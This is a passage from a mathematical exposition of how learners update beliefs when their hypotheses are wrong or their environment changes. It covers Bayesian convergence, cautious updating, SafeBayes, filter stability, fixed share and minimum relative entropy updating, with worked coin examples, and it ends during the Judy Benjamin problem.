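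The bound assumes nothing about the environment, so it holds even if the true distribution changes over time or the data depend on the learner's actions. However, it concerns closeness to the observed frequencies, which is useful for forecasting only if future frequencies are similar. This condition holds for independent observations from a fixed distribution, and Fudenberg and colleagues use it to add a rate of convergence to Berk's result. As observations accumulate, the weight the learner puts outside any given neighbourhood of the best hypotheses shrinks exponentially, except with a probability that also shrinks exponentially.

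### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

Berk also showed that the weights need not converge if several hypotheses tie for the lowest relative entropy. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner gives equal weight to 0.4 and 0.6, both 0.029 bits from the truth. Each heads multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tails divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow an unbiased random walk with steps of 0.585 bits.

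Such a walk returns to zero infinitely often, but it also makes ever larger excursions in both directions. With ten more heads than tails, the odds for 0.6 are about 58 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is ordinary and gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. By then, the learner is more than 99% certain of one hypothesis in about 91% of runs. Later it will be just as certain of the other, and it will keep switching between them forever.

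The learner starts with an even mixture of the two hypotheses, whose forecast matches the coin's true probabilities. Its step divergence is therefore zero before the first toss, but it is 0.027 bits when heads leads by ten. The evidence favours neither hypothesis in the long run, but a learner using Bayes' rule treats every chance surplus of heads or tails as evidence about which one is true.

The swings depend on the record as well as the tie. If heads and tails happened to alternate, the odds would forever switch between 1.5 to 1 and even. Fudenberg and colleagues use a similar record to show why their bound applies to all the nearly best hypotheses, not just the best one. After every odd-numbered toss, one hypothesis fits the record slightly better than the other, but the learner never becomes confident in it.

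### Observations that depend on each other

Shalizi extends the convergence result to data in which each observation depends on earlier ones, such as daily weather or text. For each hypothesis, he divides the relative entropy over the first n observations by n and takes the limit as n grows. This limit is the hypothesis's divergence rate, h. For independent observations, h is the relative entropy of a single observation.

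His main assumptions are these:

- Every hypothesis has a divergence rate (possibly infinite), and with probability one the log ratio between the true probability of the record and the hypothesis's, divided by n, approaches it.
- Some of the prior weight is on hypotheses with finite rates.
- The prior gives exponentially little weight to hypotheses for which this convergence is slow, and the best hypotheses are not all among the slow ones.

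Let h* be the lowest rate available under the prior. Shalizi proves that the weight of a hypothesis with rate h changes as

(1/n) log( weight ) → −( h − h* )

Over 1,000 observations, a hypothesis whose rate is 0.01 nats above the minimum, h*, loses weight by a factor of roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000. For a continuous set of hypotheses, this weight is a density. The total weight of any group of hypotheses whose lowest rate is above h* goes to zero.

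The third assumption excludes learners that keep favouring hypotheses that just reproduce the data so far. For every record, there is a hypothesis under which that record repeats for ever. It fits the existing data perfectly and usually fails soon afterwards, but by then another such hypothesis fits the longer record. If the prior gives these hypotheses too much weight, they can dominate the learner's beliefs at every stage. Whether a prior avoids this problem depends partly on the true environment, so the learner can't check the assumption from the prior alone.

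In Shalizi's example, the environment produces zeros and ones, and the ones always come in blocks of even length. The learner considers every process in which the next symbol depends on some fixed number of preceding symbols and no symbol ever has probability zero. None of these is true, because the symbol after a run of ones depends on whether the run's length so far is odd or even, and a run can be longer than any fixed memory. A longer memory always allows a better approximation, so h* is zero but no hypothesis attains it. The weight keeps moving towards longer memories, and the average step divergence goes to zero. The learner comes to forecast well but never learns the rule, since it still gives a positive probability to a single one between two zeros, which the environment never produces.

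### Reacting less to the evidence

Shalizi also explains why averaging wrong hypotheses can help, crediting the argument to Scott Page. The step divergence of the mixture equals the weighted average of the hypotheses' divergences minus a term that measures how much their forecasts differ. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.7, the average divergence is 0.078 bits, but the mixture's is only 0.007. This advantage disappears as Bayes' rule concentrates the weight on one hypothesis.

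Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a learner that moves only part of the way towards the weights that Bayes' rule prescribes:

new weights = (1 − γ) × old weights + γ × Bayesian weights

Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards proposed this rule in 1966 to describe how people revise their beliefs. Bervoets and colleagues let γ shrink as observations accumulate, since experiments suggest that people react less to each new observation the more they have already seen. γ must not shrink so quickly that the learner stops learning, but γ = 1/n and γ = 1/√n both work. They prove that, with finitely many hypotheses and outcomes and independent observations, the learner's forecast then converges to the mixture of hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, this mixture puts a weight of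 two thirds on 0.4 and one third on 0.7, so the forecast converges to the true probability, 0.5.

With the tied coin, suppose the learner is nearly certain of 0.6, so the weight on 0.4 is tiny. Under Bayes' rule, a tails multiplies that weight by about 1.5 and a heads by about 2/3, so one of each leaves it unchanged. With γ = 0.1, the factors are 1.05 and 0.967, so one of each raises it by 1.5%. A hypothesis with little weight therefore regains some, and the weights drift back towards one half from either side. If γ shrinks over time, each toss has less effect and the random ups and downs average out while the drift adds up, so the weights settle at one half. If γ is small but constant, they keep fluctuating but stay near one half most of the time.

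The same mixture solves Kelly's problem of how to divide money among assets for the fastest long-run growth, with each hypothesis treated as an asset.

Better forecasts don't always mean better beliefs about which hypothesis is right. In one of Bervoets and colleagues' examples, a learner wants to know which of two states the world is in. In the actual state, a signal appears two thirds of the time, but the learner wrongly thinks it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% in the other. Bayes' rule makes the learner certain of the wrong state, while the cautious rule leaves a weight of 7/24 on the right one. If the two percentages are swapped, Bayes' rule makes the learner certain of the right state, while the cautious rule gives that state a weight of only 17/24. In both cases, the cautious learner's forecast of the signal matches its actual frequency.

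The cautious rule also finds the true hypothesis when the learner's set contains it, but it can be extremely slow. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.8 and the learner starts with equal weights on 0.8 and 0.5. After 100 tosses, a Bayesian learner's odds against the false hypothesis are typically more than 100 million to 1. With γ = 1/n, the false hypothesis still has a weight of roughly 15% after a million tosses. With γ = 1/√n, its weight after the same number of tosses is typically less than 0.1%.

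### Regression with the wrong kind of noise

In the cases so far, a misspecified learner has approached its best hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a common statistical method that can fail to do this for a very long time.

In the simplest example, the learner predicts a number y from a number x. For half the observations, chosen at random, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y is normally distributed around zero. For the other half, x and y are both exactly 0. The learner considers polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with normal noise. These hypotheses are wrong only in assuming that the noise is the same size at every x. Among them, the flat line y = 0 has the lowest relative entropy from the truth and makes the best predictions of y. It also belongs to the simplest class of curves, which has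 substantial prior weight.

A Bayesian learner nevertheless puts most of its weight on complicated curves that are much further from the truth, and it predicts y poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen find the same in experiments with many separate predictors, only four of which matter. The learner eventually recovers, but it needs far more data than it would if its assumption about the noise were correct. Their simulations suggest that it would never recover with infinitely many predictors, although they don't prove this.

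The cause is again a mixture that is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. The complicated curves agree near x = 0, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture gives a narrow forecast at x = 0 and a wide one at other values. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis can do. The mixture therefore has a low log loss, even though the curves in it are bad and their average predicts y badly.

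Measured by relative entropy, the learner does well. Its total divergence stays within the usual limit and for a while is lower than that of the best hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen write in the longer 2014 version of their paper that "standard Bayes is just fine" for anyone interested in log loss. The failure matters to someone who wants accurate predictions of y, or a hypothesis that can be trusted on its own.

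Their remedy is to raise each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before updating:

new w(ν) ∝ old w(ν) × ν(x)^η

Bayes' rule has a learning rate of η = 1, and with η = 0 the learner's beliefs never change. A lower rate can help in the example of the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for 0.7 over 0.4 by 1.75 after heads and by 0.5 after tails, or 1.125 on average. If 0.4 were true, the average would be 1, which is why a true hypothesis is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. With η = 0.34 the average for the fair coin falls to 1, so the chance that the odds for 0.7 ever grow tenfold is at most 10%. Grünwald and van Ommen show that when η is low enough to keep this average at or below 1 for every hypothesis, the update is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a different set of hypotheses, one of which is true.

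The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so their SafeBayes method chooses it from the data. For each of several values, it goes through the observations in order, averages the hypotheses' individual log losses using their current weights, and adds up these averages. It then picks the value with the lowest total. Using the log loss of the mixture instead would favour values close to 1, because the mixture does well even when the hypotheses in it are bad. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chooses a rate of about 0.4 and predicts well. In the experiments with many predictors, it needs about twice as many observations as it does with correct hypotheses, which is reasonable because half the points carry little information. When the hypotheses are correct, it does slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

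The cautious rule of Bervoets and colleagues suits a learner that needs the best forecast its hypotheses can produce together, while a lower learning rate suits one that needs a single good hypothesis. With a constant η, the learner still becomes certain of its best hypothesis, so with hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.7 it keeps losing 0.029 bits per toss. For the tied coin, a lower η makes each step smaller, but no positive η stops the swings. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that a lower rate cannot solve some problems of misspecification.

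### Why not enlarge the hypothesis set?

One could object that a learner with bad hypotheses should get better ones instead of changing how it updates. If the learner with the tied coin adds 0.5 to its set and gives all three hypotheses equal weight, its total divergence cannot exceed 1.58 bits. Halving the old weights to make room for new hypotheses raises the limit on total divergence by only 1 bit.

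It is hard to know which hypotheses to add. Shalizi notes that people rarely know that one of their hypotheses describes the real process exactly. A larger set can also make the calculations impractical. Bervoets and colleagues suggest keeping a simple set whose mixtures can approximate many distributions, and updating cautiously. In one of their examples, a learner assumes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health, but diet affects sleep. Mixtures of distributions in which diet and sleep are independent can reproduce the dependence, so the cautious learner's forecasts become correct even though none of its hypotheses is true.

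Adding hypotheses that are also wrong can do harm if the goal is something other than low log loss. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of available predictors from 50 to 100, the Bayesian learner took longer to recover. When the learner's assumption about the noise was correct, the extra predictors made almost no difference. Hypotheses in which the noise varies with x would address the mistake of assuming constant noise, but including them requires first suspecting that the noise varies.

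A learner can sometimes find evidence in its record that none of its hypotheses is true. If the cautious rule's weights settle on a mixture of distinct hypotheses instead of a single one, the set doesn't contain the truth. Another sign is a mixture that forecasts much better than every hypothesis in it. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability of at most e^(−K) to its mixture beating a hypothesis drawn from the prior by at least K nats in total. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 observations.

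## Environments that change while the learner watches

Old observations can mislead a learner if the thing they describe has since changed. A Bayesian learner that knows how its environment changes can start with a wrong belief and still, on average, get no further from the beliefs of a learner that started with the right one. A learner that assumes nothing changes may become slower and slower to notice when something does.

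Suppose a dealer has two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. Before each flip, he secretly swaps the coin in use for the other with probability 0.1. The learner sees the flips but not the coin, which is the hidden state. Estimating a hidden state from noisy observations by Bayes' rule is known as filtering, and it has two steps:

- In the forecast step, the learner allows for a possible swap. If its weight on coin A is b, the new weight is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b).
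- In the observation step, it sees the flip and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Two learners know all these probabilities but start with different beliefs about which coin the dealer picks first. The first learner correctly believes that he picks coin A 90% of the time, while the second believes that he picks it 30% of the time. The table shows both learners' weights through one round and the relative entropy from the first learner's weights to the second's.

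| | First learner's weight on A | Second learner's weight on A | Relative entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 1.146 |
| After the forecast step | 0.820 | 0.340 | 0.704 |
| After heads (chance 0.692) | 0.948 | 0.673 | 0.330 |
| After tails (chance 0.308) | 0.532 | 0.114 | 0.752 |
| Average after the flip | | | 0.460 |

### Why the forecast step can't widen the gap

Baez and Pollard prove this for states that change in continuous time. Let p and q be two distributions over the states, and let r(j→i) be the rate at which state j turns into state i. Both distributions change at these same rates. For each pair of states, define

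s = pᵢqⱼ / (pⱼqᵢ)

Moves from j to i change D(p‖q) in two ways. Their effect on p changes it at the rate r(j→i) pⱼ ln s, and their effect on q changes it at the rate r(j→i) pⱼ (1 − s). Adding up all the moves gives

rate of change of D(p‖q) = Σ r(j→i) pⱼ ( ln s + 1 − s )

The rates and probabilities can't be negative, and ln s is never more than s − 1, so no term in the sum is positive and D(p‖q) can't rise. The proof still works if the rates vary over time, as long as they are the same for both distributions.

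When the environment changes in separate steps, as with the dealer's swaps, the chain rule gives a short proof using the learners' joint beliefs about the old and new states. The learners agree on how the new state depends on the old one, so the relative entropy for the pair of states equals the relative entropy for the old state. The relative entropy for the pair also equals the relative entropy for the new state plus a term that can't be negative, so the relative entropy for the new state is no larger than for the old one.

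The forecast step can even make an infinite relative entropy finite. If the second learner had been certain of coin B, the relative entropy would have fallen from infinity to 2.07 bits, because the possible swap gives coin A a weight of 0.1. In a fixed environment, a hypothesis with weight zero stays at zero. The relative entropy doesn't fall if the movement isn't random. For example, if the dealer swapped the coins before every flip, each learner would just swap its two weights.

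### Why the observation step narrows it on average

In the example, tails widens the gap from 0.704 to 0.752 bits, but heads is more likely and narrows it to 0.330. The chain rule shows why the average must fall or stay the same. The learners agree on how likely heads is with each coin, so the relative entropy between their beliefs about the coin and the flip together is still 0.704 bits. Part of this is the relative entropy between their forecasts of the flip, which is 0.244 bits. The rest is the expected relative entropy between their beliefs about the coin once they have seen the flip:

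expected gap after the flip = gap before the flip − D(first forecast‖second forecast)

This extends the one-step identity for a fixed environment. If the first learner knew the true state for certain, the gap would equal the second learner's belief divergence.

Since neither step raises the expected gap, its falls over a run can't total more than the starting gap. The second learner's wrong starting belief therefore adds at most 1.146 bits to its expected log loss, however many flips it sees. This bound holds only if the learner knows the swap probability and the two coins' biases.

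### When the gap vanishes

Even if the relative entropy never rises on average, it need not fall to zero. McDonald and Yüksel (2018), in *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability*, note that Clark, Ocone and Coumarbatch showed that it never rises on average in continuous time, but not that it falls to zero.

Suppose a dial has four positions. At each step it either stays put or advances one position, with equal probability, and a light shows whether the position is odd or even. Every move changes the light, so the learner can follow the dial's movements exactly. But if it doesn't know whether the dial started at position 1 or position 3, it will never find out. If one learner gives starting position 1 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, with the rest on position 3, the relative entropy of the first learner's beliefs with respect to the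 second's stays at 1.146 bits forever.

After many steps, the dial is equally likely to be in any of its four positions, wherever it started. Chigansky and Liptser, in *Stability of Nonlinear Filters in Nonmixing Case*, point out that this property doesn't guarantee that learners forget a wrong starting belief. The usual remedy is to assume a stronger condition on how the state moves, called mixing. In its strictest form, mixing requires every state to have at least some minimum probability of moving to every other in a single step, and the dial doesn't meet this requirement. Chigansky and Liptser show that it can be relaxed.

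Noise in the observations can help make the gap vanish. In *The Stability of Conditional Markov Processes and Markov Chains in Random Environments*, van Handel (2009) considers a hidden state whose starting point eventually stops affecting its distribution, and observations noisy enough that none of them rules out a state. He proves that the starting point then also stops mattering when the observations are given, which is the key to making the gap vanish. If the light on the dial sometimes showed the wrong result, the learner could no longer follow every move with certainty, and its starting belief would gradually stop mattering.

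The gap can also vanish because the observations reveal the state. In the coin example, the learners' forecasts of heads always differ by 0.6 times the difference between their weights on coin A. The total divergence between the forecasts is limited, so the forecasts, and therefore the weights, must converge. This would happen even if the dealer never swapped the coins. McDonald and Yüksel generalise the idea to states that can take infinitely many values. Their main condition is that the expected value of some function of the next few observations can approximate any bounded, continuous function of the state. For the relative entropy to go to zero, they also require it to be finite at some point and the probabilities of moving between states to be sufficiently smooth.

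In *Stability of the Nonlinear Filter for Slowly Switching Markov Chains*, Chigansky bounds how fast the effect of a wrong initial belief disappears when the environment's state rarely changes. The bound depends on the relative entropies between the observation distributions of different states, and it hardly changes as switches become rarer, provided they don't stop altogether.

### A learner that assumes nothing changes

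Suppose a learner considers the same two coins but thinks the dealer never swaps them. Once the dealer swaps them, the learner's model is misspecified, because neither coin alone produced the whole record.

Each heads multiplies the learner's odds for coin A by 4, and each tails divides them by 4. While the dealer uses coin A, the log odds rise by an average of 1.2 bits per flip. After a swap they fall at the same rate, so after n flips of coin A, the learner needs about n flips of coin B to return to even odds. For most of that time it is nearly certain of the wrong coin and loses 1.2 bits per flip. For the learner that allows for swaps, the odds before a flip are never more than 9 to 1 against either coin, so a few flips are usually enough to switch which coin it favors.

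A richer hypothesis set doesn't solve the problem, because each new observation counts for less as the learner accumulates more of them. With a uniform prior over all biases, a learner that has seen 80 heads in 100 flips puts the probability of heads at 0.794. If the next 100 flips contain only 20 heads, its forecast drops to 0.5. But if it had first seen 800 heads in 1,000 flips, the same 100 flips would lower its forecast only from 0.799 to 0.745.

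### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a simple remedy called fixed share. After each Bayesian update, every hypothesis gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the learner divides equally among the others. With k hypotheses, the rule is

new w(ν) = (1 − α) × Bayesian w(ν) + α × (1 − Bayesian w(ν)) / (k − 1)

With two hypotheses and α = 0.1, this is the forecast step for the dealer's coins. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, show that under log loss, fixed share is Bayesian updating for a hidden state that determines which hypothesis applies at each step. (Herbster and Warmuth's method also covers other kinds of loss.)

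This interpretation leads to a limit on the learner's extra log loss. The learner in effect mixes over every possible schedule, meaning every sequence of hypotheses. As with the limit for a fixed environment, its probability for the record is at least the contribution from any one schedule. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, and the best schedule switches three times in 1,000 steps. The prior weight of that schedule is 1/10 for the first hypothesis, times α/9 for each switch, times 1 − α for each of the 996 times it doesn't switch. The learner's extra log loss compared with the schedule is therefore at most

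log 10 + 3 log( 9/α ) + 996 log( 1/(1 − α) )

The best switching rate is α = 3/999, the actual frequency of switches. The three terms are then 3.3, 34.7 and 4.3 bits, which gives a limit of 42.3 bits. This is only 2.2 bits more than the 40.1 bits needed to specify one schedule from a list of all those with three switches. The limit holds whatever process produced the record. If each hypothesis in the schedule is true while it applies, the total divergence is also at most 42.3 bits.

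The learner has to choose α before it knows how often switches will occur.

| Switching rate α | Limit on extra log loss, bits |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 52.8 |
| 0.003 (best) | 42.3 |
| 0.01 | 47.2 |
| 0.1 | 174.2 |

Setting the switching rate α 30 times too low adds about 10 bits to the loss here, while setting it about 30 times too high adds over 130. With α = 0, which is Bayes' rule for a fixed truth, the added loss has no upper limit because any schedule with switches has zero weight. Koolen and de Rooij show that the added loss from a wrong rate can grow in proportion to the length of the run, and they describe alternatives that learn the rate from the data or lower it over time.

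### Frequent change leaves a lasting divergence

If the environment keeps changing, even an ideal learner can't match the forecasts of someone who sees the hidden state. Suppose that before each flip, somebody tells the learner which coin the dealer used last time. If it was coin A, the best forecast for heads is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The true probability is 0.8 if the dealer kept the coin and 0.2 if he swapped it. The step divergence is 0.014 bits in the first case and 0.920 in the second, so the average is

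0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 0.920 = 0.105 bits

The result is the same if the last coin was B. A learner that sees only the flips has less information, so its average step divergence from the probabilities for the coin in use is at least 0.105 bits, however long it watches. Over 1,000 flips, the total averages at least 105 bits. If the dealer swapped with probability one half, the past flips would not help predict the next one, and the best forecast would always be 0.5, with a step divergence of 0.278 bits.

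Rare changes cost much less. Averaging the fixed-share limit over random schedules shows that, in the long run, the average step divergence is at most

α log( 1/α ) + (1 − α) log( 1/(1 − α) ) + α log( k − 1 )

If the dealer swaps the coins once in 1,000 flips on average, this is 0.011 bits per flip.

This lasting divergence is measured against someone who sees which coin is in use. If "the environment" instead means the distribution of the flips alone, with the swaps treated as part of its randomness, a learner with the right dynamics and starting belief has a step divergence of zero.

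### Large internal errors, small output errors

A learner may also only approximate the forecast step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* that an approximate filter's internal quantities can be arbitrarily far from an exact filter's while the relative entropy between the two filters' outputs goes to zero.

They compare filters by their log odds between states. With two states, a switch probability of q and current log odds of h, their approximate filter replaces the exact forecast step with

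new log odds = L tanh( (1 − 2q)h / L ), where L = ln( (1 − q)/q )

Tanh levels off at 1, so the new log odds never exceed L, which is also the exact filter's limit. The table shows both forecast steps applied to the same starting odds, chosen so that h = L/2.

| Switch probability | Odds before | Odds after, exact | Odds after, approximate | Difference in log odds, nats | Relative entropy, bits |
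|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 593 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.0002 |
| One in a trillion | 1,000,000 to 1 | 999,999 to 1 | 351,000 to 1 | 1.05 | 0.000001 |

The difference in log odds between the two filters grows without limit as the switch probability approaches zero and the starting odds rise, not as a single run gets longer. But both filters become nearly certain of the same state, so they differ only in how small a probability they give the other states, which hardly affects the relative entropy. The theorem covers any fixed number of states.

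Wen and colleagues prove a second theorem, about whole runs of observations. It assumes that each state produces normally distributed measurements with its own mean and the same variance, and that every switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other states. The expected relative entropy between the two filters' final beliefs about the state then goes to zero as switches become rarer. If both learners use the correct dynamics to forecast the next measurement, their forecasts are at least as close to each other as their beliefs are, by the chain-rule argument above.

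The theorem covers only short runs, whose length is proportional to ln(1/q), where q is the switch probability. In a typical case with q at one in a million, a run has 15 steps and almost certainly contains no switch. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the approximate filter recovers well after a change. It also doesn't cover cases where the number of states grows as switches become rarer, or show when an internal error must harm the output.

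Wen and colleagues simulated longer runs with two states and two switch probabilities. The approximate filter stayed close to the exact one, as did a filter that simply capped the log odds at L. A filter with no cap did badly. With a switch probability of 1 in 256 and runs of 2,048 steps, its average relative entropy from the exact filter was 5.53 nats, or about 8 bits. Its log odds build up between switches, so it reacts slowly when the state changes, much like a learner that assumes a fixed truth. The researchers also trained neural networks on the task, but the results didn't establish that such networks learn to filter this way. Some networks that did well on short runs failed on long ones.

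## Learning a true constraint by changing beliefs as little as possible

Learners sometimes receive a fact about probabilities instead of observing an event. A gambler might learn that a loaded die averages 4.5 without seeing any rolls. He can't apply Bayes' rule to this fact unless he had already considered how likely he was to hear it. A common alternative is minimum relative entropy updating, in which the learner adopts, from the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the one with the least relative entropy to its old beliefs. If the constraint fixes an average and the environment satisfies it, the environment's relative entropy to the learner's beliefs falls by exactly the relative entropy of the new beliefs to the old ones.

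Let q be the learner's old beliefs. The learner's new beliefs, q*, are the distribution r that minimizes D(r‖q) among all distributions satisfying the constraint. Because the new beliefs are the first argument, D(r‖q) is the information gained in moving from q to r, so the learner gains as little information as the constraint allows. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, describes the idea as not jumping to unwarranted conclusions.

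### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Suppose the learner finds out that an event E is true, so E must now have probability 1. For every r that satisfies this constraint,

D(r‖q) = log( 1/q(E) ) + D( r ‖ q given E )

The first term is the same for every candidate r, and the second is zero only if r equals q conditioned on E. The rule therefore gives ordinary conditioning. Peter Williams used this agreement in 1980 to argue that minimum relative entropy is the general principle behind Bayesian updating.

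Richard Jeffrey studied evidence that changes some probabilities without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. Suppose a learner thinks the cloth is equally likely to be blue or green, and that 20% of blue cloth and 60% of green cloth is wool. The glimpse raises its probability for blue to 0.7. Jeffrey's rule keeps the 20% and the 60%, so the probability of wool falls from 0.4 to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. In general, if the possibilities A₁, A₂, … receive new probabilities g₁, g₂, …, an outcome x in Aᵢ gets

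q*(x) = gᵢ × q(x given Aᵢ)

This also minimises relative entropy. By the chain rule, D(r‖q) is the sum of two parts. The first is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities of the Aᵢ, which the constraint fixes. The second is an average of the relative entropies between the new and old probabilities within each Aᵢ, which is zero when those probabilities don't change.

*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) states that Jeffrey's rule is valid only when the evidence leaves the probabilities conditional on each Aᵢ unchanged. For instance, if a learner considers the order of three trials irrelevant, news about the number of successes leaves all orders with the same number of successes equally likely. But if wool also looks duller than cotton by candlelight, the glimpse is direct evidence about the fabric, and the rule gives the wrong answer.

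The loaded die needs more than either rule, because its constraint fixes an average and not the probability of any event. If a learner who thought the die fair hears that it averages 4.5, its new probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six, with each number 1.45 times as likely as the one before. When a constraint fixes the average of some quantity f(x) at a, the solution has the form

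q*(x) = c q(x) e^(λf(x))

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ makes the average equal a. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives this with Lagrange multipliers. For the die, f(x) is the number rolled and e^λ is 1.45.

### The Pythagorean identity

Let p be the true distribution, and suppose it satisfies the constraint. The fall in divergence from the truth, in nats, is

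D(p‖q) − D(p‖q*) = Σ p(x) ln( q*(x)/q(x) ) = ln c + λ Σ p(x) f(x) = ln c + λa

The result depends on p only through the average of f, which the constraint fixes. It is therefore the same for every distribution that satisfies the constraint, including q* itself. With p = q*, the left side is D(q*‖q), so

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q*) + D(q*‖q)

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, calls this an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with relative entropy in place of squared distance.

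Suppose a learner gives three outcomes equal probability, while their true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Someone tells it that the first outcome has probability 0.6. The learner moves to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), splitting the remaining 0.4 equally because it had no reason to favour either of the other two. Its divergence from the truth falls from 0.2895 bits to 0.0755, and the difference of 0.2140 bits equals the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. If the true probabilities were (0.6, 0.4, 0), the divergence from the truth would fall from 0.6140 bits to 0.4000, again by 0.2140. The learner can calculate this reduction without knowing the true probabilities of the other two outcomes.

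A learner can satisfy a true constraint and still move further from the truth. If it jumped to (0.6, 0.05, 0.35), it would be 0.595 bits from the truth, further than when it started. No other choice can guarantee as large a fall as the minimum relative entropy rule, because the truth might be q* itself, and every other belief is some distance from q*.

An observation drawn from the environment lowers belief divergence only on average, so a flip that lands tails can move a learner away from the truth about the coin. This is consistent with the identity for minimum relative entropy updating, of which conditioning on an observation is a special case, because the identity covers the learner's beliefs about the coin and the flip together. Take the earlier learner with equal weights on 0.8 and 0.5, where 0.8 is true. Before the flip, it gives the combination of the 0.8 coin and tails a probability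 of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the divergence is 3.32 bits. After tails, only the coin is in doubt, and the divergence is 1.81 bits. The fall of 1.51 bits equals the log loss on tails, but the learner's divergence about the coin alone has risen from 1 bit to 1.81 bits.

### Limits and repeated constraints

Some constraints give only a range. If a learner puts the probability of heads at 0.75 and hears that the true value is at most 0.5, it moves to 0.5, a distance of 0.208 bits. If the true probability is 0.4, the divergence between the truth and the learner's beliefs falls by 0.366 bits, more than the distance moved. Csiszar proves that the fall is never smaller than the distance moved if the constraint is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions that satisfy it also satisfies it. He also shows that the fall can be larger when infinitely many averages are fixed at once.

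A learner may receive several true constraints. Suppose the learner at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) hears that the second outcome has probability 0.3. If it keeps both constraints, it arrives at the truth. If it applies only the new one, it moves to (0.525, 0.3, 0.175), which violates the first. This still brings it closer to the truth, at 0.035 bits, because the truth satisfies the new constraint. Applying the first constraint again brings it to 0.018 bits, and alternating between the two converges to beliefs that satisfy both. Statisticians use this method, iterative proportional fitting, to adjust a table to known row and column totals. Csiszar proves that it converges to the distribution with the least relative entropy to the starting table when the number of outcomes is finite and the constraints are compatible with that table.

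### False constraints and small samples

If the constraint is false, the learner can move away from the truth. Suppose the learner with three equally likely outcomes hears that the first has probability 0.6, but the truth is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its divergence rises from 0.014 bits to 0.117 bits. The same update would reduce the divergence if the true probability of the first outcome were above about 0.465, so a constraint can be useful without being exact. Becoming certain of something false is much worse because it can make the divergence infinite.

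An average from a small sample is usually a false constraint, because it rarely equals the true average. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the learner starts with equal probabilities, 0.290 bits away. It sees five independent observations and treats the fraction showing the first outcome as that outcome's exact probability.

| Times the first outcome appears | Chance | Divergence from the truth afterwards, bits |
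|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | infinite |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.626 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.192 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.075 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.226 |
| 5 | 7.8% | infinite |

About one sample in six leaves the learner further from the truth than before. With 100 observations, sampling error typically adds only about 0.007 bits to the 0.075 bits that would remain if the learner knew the exact probability. A Bayesian learner with a suitable prior avoids the infinite values by treating the five results as observations.

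Bissiri and Walker offer a way to use information that isn't an observation without treating it as an exact constraint. If an expert says that an unknown quantity θ is close to zero, the learner can assign each value of θ a loss of wθ², where a larger w means more trust in the expert. Their rule then multiplies the old density by e^(−wθ²) and rescales it. If the old beliefs are a bell curve with average 2 and standard deviation 1, and w is 1.5, the new average and standard deviation are both 0.5. But someone has to choose w, and the guarantee for true constraints no longer applies.

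### The Judy Benjamin problem

Van Fraassen raised a well-known objection to the rule with a story based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. Blue and Red territory are each divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Just before her radio fails, her headquarters tells her that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area.

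Most people think that the message tells her nothing about whether she is in Red territory. In that case, Blue keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two Red areas get 3/8 and 1/8. The minimum relative entropy rule disagrees. Let r be her new probability of being in Red territory. Changing the odds between the Red areas from 1:1 to 3:1 is a relative entropy of 0.189 bits, which counts only to the extent that she believes she is there. By the chain rule, the distance she moves is

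r log(2r) + (1 − r) log( 2(1 − r) ) + 0.189r

The sum of the first two terms is smallest at r = 1/2, but the last term decreases as r falls. The total is smallest when the odds of Red to Blue are 2^(−0.189), or 0.877 to 1. So the probability of Blue rises to 0.533, and the Red areas have probabilities of 0.351 and 0.117.

If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue would have risen to 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as his figure approaches 1. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to "indulge in wishful thinking" about the danger. Any figure other than 1/2 raises the probability of Blue, whichever Red area the message favours.

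The Pythagorean identity helps explain this result. Suppose the officer's figure is a true frequency, so that three quarters of all patrols lost in Red territory are in the Headquarters area. The table shows how much the divergence from the patrols' true distribution falls under each answer.

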